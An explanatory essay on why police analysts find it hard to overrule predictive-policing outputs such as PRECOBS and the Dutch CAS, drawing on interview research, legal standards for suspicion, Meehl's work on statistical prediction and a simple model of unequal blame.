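# Why police operators find it hard to overrule algorithmic outputs with experience or gut feeling

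## What overriding an algorithm requires of a police operator

Police forces in Europe and North America use software to forecast where burglaries will happen, score offenders and victims for risk, and match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Forces usually have a member of staff review the software's output before officers act on it, and they cite that person's power to reject it when critics worry about errors. In practice, at least some of these staff find it harder to reject an output than this suggests.

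An analyst in a burglary unit might receive an alert about a flat that was broken into two days ago. The software is built on the assumption that professional burglars soon return to the same neighbourhood, so it has drawn a risk area around the flat that will stay active for a week. The analyst has worked on this part of the city for years and doesn't expect another burglary. If asked why, she would say that it doesn't feel like a series. She is allowed to reject the alert, but she would have to give a reason, and give it again if there were a burglary inside the area that week, so she accepts it.

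The analyst is a composite, and her predicament comes from interviews in German and Swiss police departments. Egbert and Leese (2021) report these interviews in *Data and the need for speed* and a companion chapter on humans and machines.

The *operator* is the police employee who receives a system's output and must accept, reject or change it. The *output* is an alert, a risk score, a forecast area or a possible face match. An *override* is any decision that departs from the output, which includes moving a victim from medium risk to high as well as dismissing an alert.

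The analyst can set only *experiential knowledge* against the alert, which is what an officer has learned from cases and places but has not recorded as data or rules. "Gut feeling" is the least explainable form of this knowledge, though the phrase may undersell it. In *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, a commentary written with Federico Iannacci, Karanasios (2026) describes "gut policing" as fast pattern recognition that officers build up from training, years of incidents and their colleagues. This plausibly explains where the instinct comes from, but it is not evidence that the instinct is right, since people can learn false patterns on the job as easily as true ones.

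A *stateable reason* is one that the operator can write down and somebody else can check. One operator gave Egbert and Leese the example of an alert for a flat that had stood empty for four weeks, where the intruder may only have wanted somewhere to sleep. Other people can check whether the flat was empty, but they can't check an operator's feeling that a burglary is part of a series.

Researchers have named several of the ways people go wrong with such systems. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides it into errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they act on a wrong recommendation. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to prefer human judgement even where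 the algorithm is known to be more accurate. It often begins after people see the algorithm make a mistake. *Selective adherence* means following an output when it agrees with what one already believed and discounting it when it does not. For example, an officer who accepts every alert for an estate he dislikes and rejects those for quieter streets may override alerts at a reasonable rate while adding only his prior opinion.

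De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as reading cockpit instruments, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in tasks that involve predicting what people will do. This pattern suggests that operators would trust face matching too much and crime forecasts too little, though it is only a rough guide.

Neither bias describes the analyst very well, because she doubted the alert and accepted it anyway. Three operators can accept the same alert in different states of mind. One believes it, perhaps rightly; this is automation bias only if the operator passed over available contrary evidence. Another doubts it but accepts it because she can't find a reason for her doubt that would convince a colleague. A third doubts it, possibly with good reason, but accepts it because doing so is safer for her. If nothing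 happens in the risk area, the patrol may have deterred the burglars, and nobody will blame her for accepting the alert.

The log records an acceptance whether an operator believes the output, doubts it but cannot explain why, or can explain why but fears the consequences of overriding it. A force therefore cannot use the *acceptance rate*, the share of outputs that operators leave unchanged and act on, to measure how far its staff believe the system. Each case also needs a different remedy. A course on automation bias may help operators who believe the output too readily, but it does nothing for those who already doubt it.

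### Why a number looks neutral

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the best-known account of why officials rely on numbers, the historian Theodore Porter argued that they turn to figures and fixed rules of calculation when outsiders distrust their judgement and they lack the standing to insist on it. His main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, whose staff made their cost-benefit analysis of dams and flood defences steadily more uniform as rival agencies and hostile interests attacked their projects. French state engineers also calculated, but they had an elite position and kept more discretion. When Parliament wanted rules from Victorian actuaries, they answered that the work needed an actuary's judgement.

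On Porter's account, a number suits a distrusted official because it seems to remove personal judgment from the decision, since anyone who does the sum should get the same answer. Porter was not writing about police software, but the police fit his description fairly well. A force accused of prejudice can defend a patrol more easily if a program chose the street than if a sergeant did. An operator who overrides the program brings personal judgment back into the decision, which makes the patrol harder to defend.

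People made choices that nobody can see in the finished score, starting with the choice of data. This kind of forecast relies mainly on the place, time and method of a burglary and what was stolen, which an officer records on a form at the scene. If the householder has been on holiday, the time of the break-in may be a range of hours or of weeks. The marks on the window might count as "levering" or as "drilling", and the victim may not yet know what is missing. Egbert and Leese point out that two officers with the same training can record the same scene differently. One of their interviewees described victims who report a burglary five days late. The software treats the offence as new and produces an alert that the police can do nothing useful with.

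Somebody also has to choose what a score predicts and how high it must be before anyone acts. One example from outside policing is the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. Staff there decide whether to investigate calls about possible neglect or abuse, and a tool shows them a score from 1 to 20. The score comes from two models, one estimating the chance that the authorities will place a child outside the home and the other the chance that somebody will call the hotline about the child again. Both events are actions by adults or agencies, and neither is the same as harm to the child. The developers converted each probability into a rank, so a 20 marks the top 5% of cases rather than a particular probability. The screen shows the highest rank that any child in the family received from either model. If the placement score reaches 18,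 a threshold that another county might have set at 16 or 19, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

For a time the Allegheny scores were also partly wrong, because a fault in the database queries returned zeros for some of the inputs. Workers saw the same kind of number as before, yet they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score misstated the risk, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. This is evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes, and it weakens any claim that operators simply obey. But many of the errors were mild, and the workers also had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them much more material for a reason they could state than the burglary analyst has.

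### Why police officers learn not to cite a hunch

In October 1963, Cleveland detective Martin McFadden noticed two men on a street corner. LibreTexts' *Terry v. Ohio (1968)*, an edited text of the United States Supreme Court's opinion, gives his testimony. He had been a policeman for 39 years and had patrolled that part of downtown for 30, and he could not say precisely what first drew his eye to the men. "They didn't look right to me at the time," he said. He watched for ten to twelve minutes while they took turns walking past the same shop window and peering in, about a dozen times in all. He then stopped them, patted them down and found two revolvers.

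The Court upheld the search because of what McFadden saw in those minutes. It held that judges should give due weight to the reasonable inferences an officer draws from specific facts in light of experience, and none to a mere "hunch". American law therefore lets officers use experience to interpret facts, but not to replace them. McFadden had enough time and a clear enough view of the street to turn his unease into something he could explain to a court, which an operator with a few fields on a screen often can't do.

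English law sets much the same test. Under Code A, the Home Office's *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE)* (2023) code on stop and search, an officer who needs reasonable grounds must genuinely suspect that the person is carrying the item sought. The suspicion must also have an objective basis, so that a reasonable person with the same information would be entitled to share it. An instinct that the officer cannot explain or justify to an objective observer "can never amount to reasonable grounds". Supervisors and courts may call on officers to justify a search, and misuse of the power can lead to disciplinary action. The Court of Appeal (2008) endorsed a similar two-part test for arrests: the officer must in fact have suspected the person, and there must have been reasonable cause to do so. The judge decides the second part on a purely objective standard. College of Policing guidance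 on cannabis searches prompts officers to consider how their grounds would sound to a reasonable person.

There is a good case for requiring officers to explain their suspicions, because an unexplained instinct and a prejudice look the same to others, and sometimes to the officer too. Code A forbids officers to base suspicion on race, age or stereotypes about groups, but a hunch that nobody has to explain may rest on little else. Justice Douglas, who dissented in *Terry*, thought that even the majority's standard gave the police too much power. He feared a regime in which they could seize anyone whose looks they disliked.

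Still, these rules govern the use of power against a person. An operator who rejects a burglary alert stops nobody, and neither *Terry* nor Code A requires a reason for leaving someone alone. Accepting a face match may lead to a stop, so the legal demand for grounds ought to fall on the officer who goes along with the output. Lowering a victim's risk score is different because the override may take protection away. Even so, a professional habit seems to carry over to the computer. An officer who has learned over a career that "it didn't look right" fails in court will presumably hesitate to offer it to a supervisor as grounds for overruling a forecast.

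### Meehl and the broken leg

Lawyers distrust hunches because nobody can check them. Psychologists also object that expert judgement tends to be less accurate than a formula. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts who weighed up cases in their heads with formulas or tables that combined the information by a fixed rule. The fixed rule did as well or better in nearly all the studies he could find. In an early comparison on parole, a simple tally of 21 favourable factors was slightly worse than psychiatrists at predicting which prisoners would succeed on release, but much better at predicting which would fail. The tally also gave an answer for every prisoner, while the psychiatrists left a sizable fraction undecided.

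Later reviewers pooled 67 studies from 56 years of research and found that statistical methods had a modest overall advantage over human judgement, about 13% in accuracy in the most rigorous group of studies. Much of this work concerns clinicians and counsellors, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to police work on burglary. But the preference for statistical methods over human judgement has spread to policing. Norwegian police, for instance, assess the risk of partner violence with a structured tool, partly to keep officers' personal prejudices out.

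Gordon Allport, another psychologist, thought the comparison rested on a fallacy. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that this delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Meehl quoted the objection but was not persuaded, because somebody has to decide about this delinquent, and people who disregard the frequencies will be wrong more often over many cases. An officer who says that a particular street is different is making Allport's argument. The officer may be right, but then needs to explain what the difference is.

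Meehl allowed an exception to following the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has broken his leg. We should disregard the formula's prediction, because broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, their effect on the evening is obvious, and anyone can check the plaster cast. The police equivalent is an arrest that nobody has yet entered in the database. According to Egbert and Leese, the official documentation for one burglary system gives this example of when an operator should reject an alert. Meehl thought such cases uncommon, and he and his colleagues later argued that experts who are free to depart from a formula find far too many of them.

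The doubts that cause difficulty in police work are mostly less clear-cut than a broken leg. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a forecast gives a 20% chance of another burglary in an area this week. The officer notices something amateurish about the first break-in that she can't quite pin down, and this cue is four times as likely to be present when no further burglary follows as when one does. The forecast puts the odds of a burglary at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The cue divides those odds by four, to 1 to 16, which is a chance of one in 17, or about 6%.

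Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 areas with a 20% forecast, 20 will have another burglary and 80 will not. Suppose the cue is present in 2 of the 20 (10%) and 32 of the 80 (40%). Then 34 areas show the cue, and only 2 of them have another burglary.

So the officer is right to lower the forecast, and a force that makes her use 20% will send a patrol on an estimate more than three times too high. But she cannot show that the ratio is four unless she has logged every occasion on which she noticed the cue, before she knew the outcome. Even with a log of 100 areas, the lower percentage would be based on only two burglaries, and one more would reduce the ratio from 4 to about 2.7. If the true ratio is two, the right estimate is 11%. If the cue has no predictive value, the estimate stays at 20%, and her confidence comes from remembering the times she was right. The cue must also tell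 her something that the forecast has not already taken into account, or she will count the same fact twice, and she may be unable to check this with a commercial system.

Her supervisor therefore also struggles to judge whether an override is sound. An officer whose ratio really is four would write the same note on the file as one who only imagines it is. The outcome of a single case will not distinguish them either, because a sound override sometimes fails. Of every seventeen areas that she correctly marks down to 6%, one on average will have a burglary that week. When that happens, the supervisor will find a forecast of 20% on record, beside a remark that the break-in looked like a one-off.

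## Burglary forecasts in Germany and Switzerland

The interviews with burglary analysts come from Egbert and Leese's *Criminal Futures* (2021), a book about how German and Swiss police work with crime forecasts. Between 2016 and 2019 they studied seven German state forces and four Swiss ones. They carried out 62 interviews, mostly with police officers, watched analysts use the software and collected 378 documents, including manuals and evaluations. Because they promised anonymity, a reader usually can't tell which force an operator belongs to. Interviews like these are good evidence of the reasons operators give, but much poorer evidence of how often each reason is decisive.

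Six of the eleven forces used a program called PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System) at some point during the research, and the book deals mainly with that program.

### How PRECOBS produces an alert

The German company IfmPt built its PRECOBS software on criminologists' *near-repeat* theory, which assumes that professional burglars soon return to the same neighbourhood. Burglars who have taken the time to learn the streets gain more from that effort if they strike again before the police react. Amateurs and angry ex-partners don't plan this way, so the software has to distinguish professional burglaries from the rest.

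Before a force starts using PRECOBS, a simulation runs through its old burglary records and picks out the areas where one break-in has often led to more. These areas vary with the season, because in winter burglars use the dark hours before people come home from work. When a new burglary occurs in one of the areas, the software compares a few recorded details with two lists. *Triggers* suggest a professional, such as a quietly drilled window or missing jewellery. *Anti-triggers* suggest somebody acting on impulse, such as a smashed window, which makes noise, or a stolen television, which is hard to carry away. If the burglary shows the right combination of triggers, the software issues an alert for the surrounding area, which usually stays active for five to seven days.

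The program's rules are simple, and it does not learn from new cases. One developer told Egbert and Leese that any capable police officer could do the same analysis. The program does it faster and without getting tired.

The police use worse data to produce forecasts this quickly. Forces keep a case-file database with checked details of each investigation, but it is updated too slowly for a forecast that loses most of its value after about 72 hours. They therefore supply PRECOBS with data from the system that tracks who is handling which report. That system may still list the time of a burglary as "weekend" long after investigators have narrowed it down. One senior officer said that a correction reclassifying a burglary as property damage can arrive three days later. Staff spend the early morning correcting what they can, run the software between ten and eleven, and have the results ready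 within about half an hour.

None of the forces sends out alerts automatically. Missing data appear on the operator's screen in yellow, triggers in blue and anti-triggers in magenta. The operator looks for anything the data leave out, then accepts or rejects the alert. Poor data are one reason for keeping a person in this role. In *Keeping the machine in check*, a conference paper from the same research, Leese suggests a second reason, which is that human oversight helps the police and politicians present the software to the public as legitimate. A force gets this benefit as long as the operator can reject alerts, even if she never does.

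When an operator accepts an alert, it becomes a one-page memo with a map. She can replace the standard 400-metre circle around the break-in with an area that follows large streets or a railway line, and she can recommend patrols only at the time of day when this burglar seems to work. These are small overrides, since they narrow the forecast without rejecting it. The memo then goes to a planning unit and on to local supervisors, who brief the patrols. Egbert and Leese point out that the memo doesn't include how likely the operator thought another burglary was. The patrols therefore cannot tell from it whether she had misgivings about the alert.

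### Reasons that a colleague can check

Some doubts cause operators little trouble. The operator who knew about the empty flat also described a burglary in which only a PlayStation went missing, which suggested drugs or a quarrel between acquaintances. Another mentioned someone who had come back for a television after a break-up. A third ruled out further burglaries when thieves had taken bicycles from a basement. A basement formally belongs to the flat, so the theft appears in the data as a domestic burglary, but the professional burglars the police hope to deter don't come for bicycles.

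In all these cases the operator accepts the near-repeat theory and corrects the facts that went into it. She can overrule the software without claiming to forecast better than it does, because she only has to show that the burglar was probably not a professional, and a colleague can check this against the list of stolen goods. These reasons resemble Meehl's broken leg but are less conclusive, since somebody who takes a PlayStation to pay for drugs may well try the flat next door.

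Operators can also reach different decisions even when they can state their reasons. One would hold back an alert if a witness had seen the burglar, because a burglar who knows he was seen is unlikely to return. Another agreed that a sighting lowers the risk, but said his team keeps the alert anyway if it knows of a series of burglaries in the area. A colleague could check both the sighting and the series, but weighing them against each other is a matter of judgement, which the second operator called a gut feeling.

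### Gut feeling as grounds for an override

Egbert and Leese expected operators to challenge the software by its own criteria, naming an anti-trigger that was missing from the data. Instead, operators often talked about gut feeling. One said that an operator sometimes has to overrule the machine on gut feeling alone, and that the feeling was mostly "not that far off".

Egbert and Leese argue from this that an operator is at a disadvantage when she disagrees with an alert. The screen shows the burglary, the rule and the triggers behind the alert, while she has only an impression. If her force expects reasons for a rejection and she can't put her impression into words, she will tend to accept the alert, even when her impression is the better guide. Egbert and Leese think it may sometimes be better, given how unreliable the data are, but they had no data on outcomes to test this. They cite one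 interview and one set of field notes as evidence that operators were expected to justify rejections, so the expectation may not have been general.

Their quotations support the argument less well than they might. They quote three operators at length on gut feeling, but only the one who spoke of overruling the machine is talking about rejecting alerts, and that operator gives no example. Another describes a wealthy district of old houses that has no burglaries all summer and then two or three in a row. This operator is sure that more will follow within days, whether or not the software classes them as near repeats. That is a reason to send a patrol, and it is more or less the near-repeat theory. The third is the operator who keeps an alert despite a sighting because of a known series.

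Much of what officers call "gut feeling" seems to be something they could write down if asked. They use the phrase when they have no official criterion to cite, even if they have a reason. Feelings that officers can't put into words are harder to find in the interviews, as one might expect, because interviews rely on people describing what they think.

In interviews, some forces estimated that they accepted about 50% of alerts, and others up to 80%. Staff who reject half of the alerts are evidently able to overrule the system, and the operator who defended doing so on gut feeling was among those who reported the lower rate. But the rejections are as hard to interpret as the acceptances. One analyst had 20 alerts active at once, far more than the patrols could cover, and described choosing among them more or less at random. Operators may have rejected some alerts because no patrol car was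 available.

PRECOBS should also be among the easier programs to overrule, because operators can see which details set off an alert. A German study, *Vorhersagen und Entscheiden*, divides police forecasting software into two kinds by how well people can understand its predictions, using PRECOBS and SKALA, the North Rhine-Westphalia police's system, as examples. If PRECOBS operators still find it hard to overrule an alert, operators of more opaque systems will probably find it harder. Egbert and Leese expect the problem to grow as forecasting software becomes more complex.

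### Why it is safer to accept a doubtful alert

An operator who can explain her doubt may still keep it to herself. Senior officers told operators to trust their own judgement and not to worry about the consequences of a wrong decision. "And there's always the possibility of rejecting the alert," one interviewee said. "That's ok." But under the official documentation, operators should reject an alert only when they know something that clearly contradicts it, such as an unrecorded arrest.

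Whether operators dared to reject alerts came up repeatedly during the fieldwork. Operators were unsure whether anybody would blame them if they dismissed an alert and a burglary followed. More than once, they hinted that it was safer to accept even a doubtful alert than to justify a wrong rejection.

Egbert and Leese cite two interviews as evidence that operators fear being blamed for rejecting an alert, but they give no example of a force blaming one. Fear alone can change what people do, though, and this fear is reasonable. If a burglary follows a rejected alert, there is a warning on file and somebody who dismissed it, whereas nobody can show that a week of patrols was pointless because they saw nothing. The temptation to defer to a computer is also much older than crime forecasting. In *Policing the Future*, Maguire quotes the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who wrote in 1972 that a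 person who follows the computer is "a little less responsible" than one who decides alone.

*Unequal blame* means that a wrong rejection has worse consequences for the operator than a wrong acceptance. Some invented numbers illustrate how much difference this can make. Suppose that an alert has a 10% chance of being right, meaning that a burglary will follow unless a patrol deters it. The force loses 5 units from a missed burglary and 1 from a wasted patrol. Its expected loss is 0.5 if the operator rejects the alert (10% of 5) and 0.9 if she accepts it (90% of 1), so she should reject it.

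More generally, if *p* is the chance that the alert is right, the expected loss is 5 × *p* from rejecting it and 1 × (1 − *p*) from accepting it. These are equal when *p* is one in six, so the force should send a patrol only if the chance of a burglary is above about 17%.

The operator herself faces different losses. A burglary after a rejected alert would mean an unpleasant conversation with her superiors and perhaps a bad reputation, so she puts that loss at 20. A wasted patrol barely affects her, so she puts it at 0.5. Her expected loss is 2 if she rejects the alert and 0.45 if she accepts it. She accepts, because the probability of a burglary is above her threshold of 0.5 divided by 20.5, or about 2.4%. Over 100 such alerts, the force loses 90 units on wasted patrols to avoid burglaries worth 50.

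She and her force agree that the chance is 10%, so better forecasting would not resolve their disagreement. The same applies to the officer who lowered a forecast from 20% to 6%. Her 6% is well below the force's threshold but well above her own, so her judgement, however good, does not change where the patrol goes. To reject the alert, she would need to know of something, such as an arrest, that reduced the chance almost to zero, which is roughly what the official documentation asks for.

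The calculation assumes that a patrol always prevents the burglary. If it succeeds only half the time, sending a patrol when the alert is right saves the force 2.5 units on average instead of 5, and the force's threshold rises to 1 in 3.5, or about 29%. The operator's threshold may stay the same, because nobody is likely to blame her for a burglary that took place with a patrol in the area. The gap between the two thresholds widens as patrols become less effective.

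A police chief could reasonably say that a burglary matters more than five wasted patrols. If it matters more than nine, the force should accept the 10% alert too, and the nervous operator is doing what her chief wants. Burglary was a political priority in these years, so a high figure isn't unreasonable. The difference between the force's threshold and the operator's also wouldn't matter if most alerts were good. A developer explaining PRECOBS to Egbert and Leese gave the example of a neighbourhood with a near-repeat quota of 45%. That was an illustration, not a measured success rate, but at anything like that level both the force and the operator would want a patrol. Unequal blame leads to bad decisions on alerts that fall between the two thresholds, and a force can't know how many there are unless it tracks what happens after its alerts.

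On these figures, the operator will reject the 10% alert only if she rates the blame for a missed burglary below 4.5. A senior officer's assurance that rejecting it is fine would have to remove more than three-quarters of the blame she expects, and she may doubt that the same officer will be the one who questions her decision later.

### Senior operators who changed the settings

When the software produced more alerts than the available patrols could cover, some operators reduced the number by changing the criteria it used to calculate risk areas. One described tightening the criteria to get fewer and better alerts, and relaxing them again when little was going on. Egbert and Leese found that only experienced, senior analysts dared to do this. Less senior operators were much less assertive when they disagreed with the software.

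They attribute the difference to operators' confidence and their willingness to take responsibility if burglars strike in an area they dropped. Training probably matters as well. PRECOBS operators typically took a two-day course from the manufacturer, and some forces were also hiring analysts straight from university. New graduates have no past cases to draw on and little standing in the force, so encouraging them to trust their experience can't help much.

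The seniors' boldness may have a less flattering explanation. An operator who rejects an alert leaves a record of the warning he dismissed. If he tightens the settings so that the alert never appears, nobody can ask why he ignored it unless the force records changes to the settings. The interview in which an operator described adjusting the criteria is also one of the two that Egbert and Leese cite for the view that accepting doubtful alerts is safer. If the same person said both, he was being consistent, because he accepted the alerts he received and adjusted the criteria to receive fewer.

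Changing the settings is a far larger override than rejecting an alert, because it affects every burglary the software processes, including those the operator has no opinion about, and he needs no reason specific to any of them. Stricter criteria may well suit a force with few cars to spare. One officer said that on busy days patrols near the city centre went from assignment to assignment and had no time for a risk area. But choosing stricter criteria means deciding how many burglaries to risk for lack of patrols, and the head of the force should make that decision openly rather than leave it to any analyst who feels sure enough.

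### Second opinions and checklists

Some forces tried to strengthen the operator's position against the software. One required operators to discuss every alert with a colleague before deciding, and to explain their view whether they were for or against it. Another force reviewed its alerts as a group each morning. Egbert and Leese describe this as a way to outnumber the machine.

A defender of the rule might say, with some justification, that its benefit isn't purely numerical. An operator who has to defend accepting an alert as well as rejecting it can't avoid the conversation by accepting, which removes one reason to accept. A colleague's questions may also turn an impression into something that can be checked. An analyst who is asked what feels wrong about a break-in may realise that the burglar walked past the jewellery and took a coat, which she had noticed but hadn't thought of as a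 reason.

However, discussing a gut feeling doesn't give operators a reason for it if none of them has one. The interviewee who described the morning discussions also said that his team kept certain alerts on a gut feeling, without formal criteria. A gut feeling is easier to act on when several people share it, but it is hardly better evidence if they all learned it in the same office.

A colleague may also share the blame. If the colleague takes half the blame for a missed burglary, the operator's share falls from 20 to 10 and her threshold rises to 4.8%, which is still too low for her to reject the 10% alert. If the colleague also takes half the blame for wasted patrols, her threshold returns to 2.4%, because the ratio between her two shares of blame is the same as before.

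Another force gave its operators a checklist. It covers whether the burglar entered the living area or only a basement or garage, how recent the burglary is, and whether anyone can narrow down the time of day. It also covers whether the burglary could be an inside job, whether a witness saw or identified the offender, and whether the police may already have arrested him. An operator whose doubt is on the list can cite her employer's own words, and her superiors will find it awkward to blame her. So the checklist probably makes rejecting an alert less risky for her, as well as easier to justify. A junior operator also benefits from whatever her senior colleagues managed to write down.

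The list includes only what they could write down. An officer who finds a break-in amateurish but can't say why gets no help from it, and her doubt may look weaker once she has checked the approved grounds and found that none applies. Some of the items are also simple enough to program into the software as anti-triggers. If the manufacturer did this for basements, operators would no longer have to reject those alerts themselves, and a larger share of the remaining disagreements would concern things nobody has managed to formalise.

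Neither remedy, as Egbert and Leese describe it, includes checking what happened after a rejection. This is a pity, because rejected alerts are in one respect a better test than accepted ones. A quiet week after an accepted alert could mean that the extra patrols worked or that the alert was wrong. When an operator rejects an alert, no extra patrol goes out, so a burglary in the area that week is fairly clear evidence against her decision. A force that rejected half of its alerts would soon have had enough cases to compare the rejections by the grounds that operators gave, including gut feeling. The operators would have needed assurance that nobody would use the results against them individually.

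### What evaluators found and which forces stopped

Evaluators have struggled to answer even the broader question of whether the software prevents burglaries. The Bavarian police tested PRECOBS in Munich and Middle Franconia from October 2014. In an announcement by the state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung), the interior minister said the software had made an important contribution to what he called a positive development, and that Bavaria would buy it or a similar product for permanent use. But burglary was also falling in areas without forecasting software, so a fall during a trial is weak evidence that the software worked.

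Baden-Württemberg commissioned an outside evaluation of its pilot in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe. Gerstner, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg, analysed police data and surveyed about 700 participants online (Gerstner, 2017). Gerstner (2019), in *Predictive Policing*, concludes that it was possible "to a certain extent" to predict where the risk of burglary would be higher, and that the preventive effects were moderate. The state's data protection commissioner interpreted the same evaluation more negatively. His office's press release, *Big Data bei der Polizei* (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2017), described the software as having hardly any positive effects. On either interpretation, operators had no good grounds for assuming that an alert must be right.

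The interior ministry gave up PRECOBS in 2019. Critics complained that burglary had by then fallen too far for anyone to judge the quality of the alerts, and that arrests in the risk areas had not increased. A second evaluation, covering 2017 and 2018, became public only in December 2022, in Gerstner and Dohse's working paper *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*.

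Elsewhere, forces chose tests that the software could more easily pass. The evaluators of SKALA in North Rhine-Westphalia used six criteria, only one of which concerned the number of burglaries and the share that police solved. Another was whether the force had managed to calculate and display its risk estimates. In Lower Saxony, evaluators of the PreMAP program could not show any direct effect on crime, but they reported better communication between units. These may be real gains for a police organisation, but an operator cannot use them to judge how often the alerts are right.

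The most striking evidence in favour of the alerts comes from the autumn of 2015, when one city sent the officers who normally patrolled its risk areas to help with the arrival of refugees. PRECOBS kept producing alerts, and a senior officer recalled that all the burglaries it forecast took place. If so, anybody who rejected one of those alerts would have been wrong. But this is one officer's recollection of a single period, and Egbert and Leese treat it as anecdotal. It is also hard to reconcile with Gerstner's more modest findings, or with the forces whose operators rejected between a fifth and a half of their alerts.

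In Switzerland, the Zurich cantonal police ended their test in 2019. They found the software hard to integrate into their computer systems, and it needed a rather high number of burglaries to be useful. Basel-Landschaft stopped in 2020 because PRECOBS no longer met its requirements for crime analysis, according to AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. AlgorithmWatch also found no link between the software and falling burglary numbers in Zurich, Aargau and Basel-Landschaft, since none of the three was among the cantons with the best results. This comparison is weak evidence, because cantons with a burglary problem have more reason to buy such software.

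It is less clear who still uses PRECOBS. The Zurich city police kept using it when the cantonal police stopped, but AlgorithmWatch gives an end date only for Basel-Landschaft and doesn't say whether Zurich city and Aargau still use it. Bavaria announced a permanent purchase, but its officers may not use the program today. Baden-Württemberg and the canton of Zurich both stressed that they had rejected PRECOBS, not forecasting in general, and the Zurich cantonal police began looking into developing their own software.

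## Patrol predictions in the Netherlands, Philadelphia and England

A PRECOBS operator who doubts an alert has to reject it on screen and may have to give reasons. Overriding an alert removes or changes it for everyone who would have acted on it. Patrol officers can often ignore a forecast by driving somewhere else, but the forecast area then stays on the map for the next shift, and the force may go on counting the forecast as accepted.

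Some researchers find that police staff defer to software, while others find that they pay it little attention. This might be because software is easy to ignore but hard to override. Studies from the Netherlands, Philadelphia and Britain partly test this explanation.

### How Dutch intelligence officers replaced the software

The Dutch national police finished the first version of their own forecasting program, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), in 2013. They took the idea from PredPol, an American program, but building their own let them avoid sharing sensitive data with a company and control what went into the forecasts. To prevent profiling, they left out data about individuals.

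CAS divides the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and forecasts common crimes such as burglary and robbery. For every square it uses three years of history in two-week steps. Each step has 47 predictive variables, of which 19 describe the population and housing (the average house price, the number of one-parent households) and 28 describe past crime (the time since the last burglary, for instance). A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the weights that best predict whether a crime followed within two weeks:

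log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇

Here *p* is the probability of a crime, each *x* is a variable and each *b* is its weight. Every week the program recalculates the probabilities and colours the squares that pass a threshold, with darker colours for higher risks.

Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, studied the people who had to interpret this map. Between October 2016 and April 2019, she spent 565 hours observing the intelligence department of one police station in a large Dutch city. Its *intelligence officers* had been back-office staff who looked up crime numbers and suspects for their colleagues. When the police introduced CAS, evaluators from the Dutch police academy proposed that these officers also adjust the predictions for local events such as an arrest, add background information, and explain why a crime was likely.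 The data scientists, one of whom said "They just get the maps," assumed that the officers could do all this without understanding the model.

At first the intelligence officers changed nothing. Police managers never really looked at the map, so each week someone had to click through 168 combinations of crime type and four-hour block and type out every prediction. The intelligence officers could have left out predictions they doubted, but they were afraid of omitting one that turned out to be right. They also wrongly assumed that the managers knew how the list was produced. The managers found the list too long to use.

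The intelligence officers then tried to get the predictions corrected at the source. They had noticed that CAS often predicted burglaries for the morning, and traced this to the crime reports. A victim who was out from eight until six can give only that range, and CAS seemed to use the start of it. When the officers suggested a different calculation, the data scientists answered that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". One intelligence officer pointed out that CAS was predicting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, and the lead developer replied that it really was a parking area. He may have been right, but the officers had given explicit reasons for both objections, and neither led to a change.

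The intelligence officers also wanted to know which variables led to a particular prediction, and one would have been content with the top three. The data scientists sent them the full list of variables and maintained that the reasoning was probably too complex for people to follow. Waardenburg largely accepts this, and attributes the opacity to the amount of data and number of predictions.

However, logistic regression is one of the easier methods to interpret. Each variable contributes its weight multiplied by its value, so the program could have compared a coloured square with an average one and listed the variables that contributed most to the difference. Such a list does not show what causes burglary, and it can mislead when variables are correlated, as house prices and household types are. But it would have helped an intelligence officer, called Fred in the study, who wanted to know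 whether a square was coloured because of past crimes or because of the people living there. He would recommend patrols in the first case and tell residents to improve their locks in the second.

After this the intelligence officers stopped arguing and edited the predictions before passing them to the managers, who had asked for "as little as possible". They cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them and added local details, such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, and sometimes the names of possible suspects. Eventually they had the local IT desk build an Excel tool for sorting police reports, and based their advice on that. They presented the advice to managers on a single slide that gave no source. The head of the department said they should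 keep these choices from the managers. The managers generally followed the advice and continued to credit CAS. This is the central finding of *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, a 2022 article by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman.

The intelligence officers had overridden an entire system without justifying it to anybody above their head of department, and it is unclear whether their advice was any better. They preferred the times from their own tool because they could explain them, but that doesn't make those times more accurate. They used to delete a burglary prediction if there had been no burglary the week before. CAS already takes account of burglaries in the previous two weeks, so they were counting the same fact twice. When they attached suspects to a prediction, they put back the kind of personal information that the developers had left out to prevent profiling.

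The station won a national award after burglaries in its area fell by 47% in a year. Its managers credited much of the fall to the algorithm, though they could not separate its effect from that of the intelligence officers' own advice. Waardenburg adds that criminals may have been moving from burglary to cybercrime.

### What Dutch patrol officers could see and contest

Patrol officers received the result as a slide at their pre-shift briefing. The slide did not distinguish CAS's predictions from what a colleague had added or chosen. In November 2017, for example, two intelligence officers had to choose between two familiar burglary hotspots and two new ones. They chose the new ones because they thought patrols would get bored with the same places. An officer could reasonably have questioned why he was driving around an unfamiliar neighbourhood, but he could not tell from the slide that colleagues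 had chosen it for variety.

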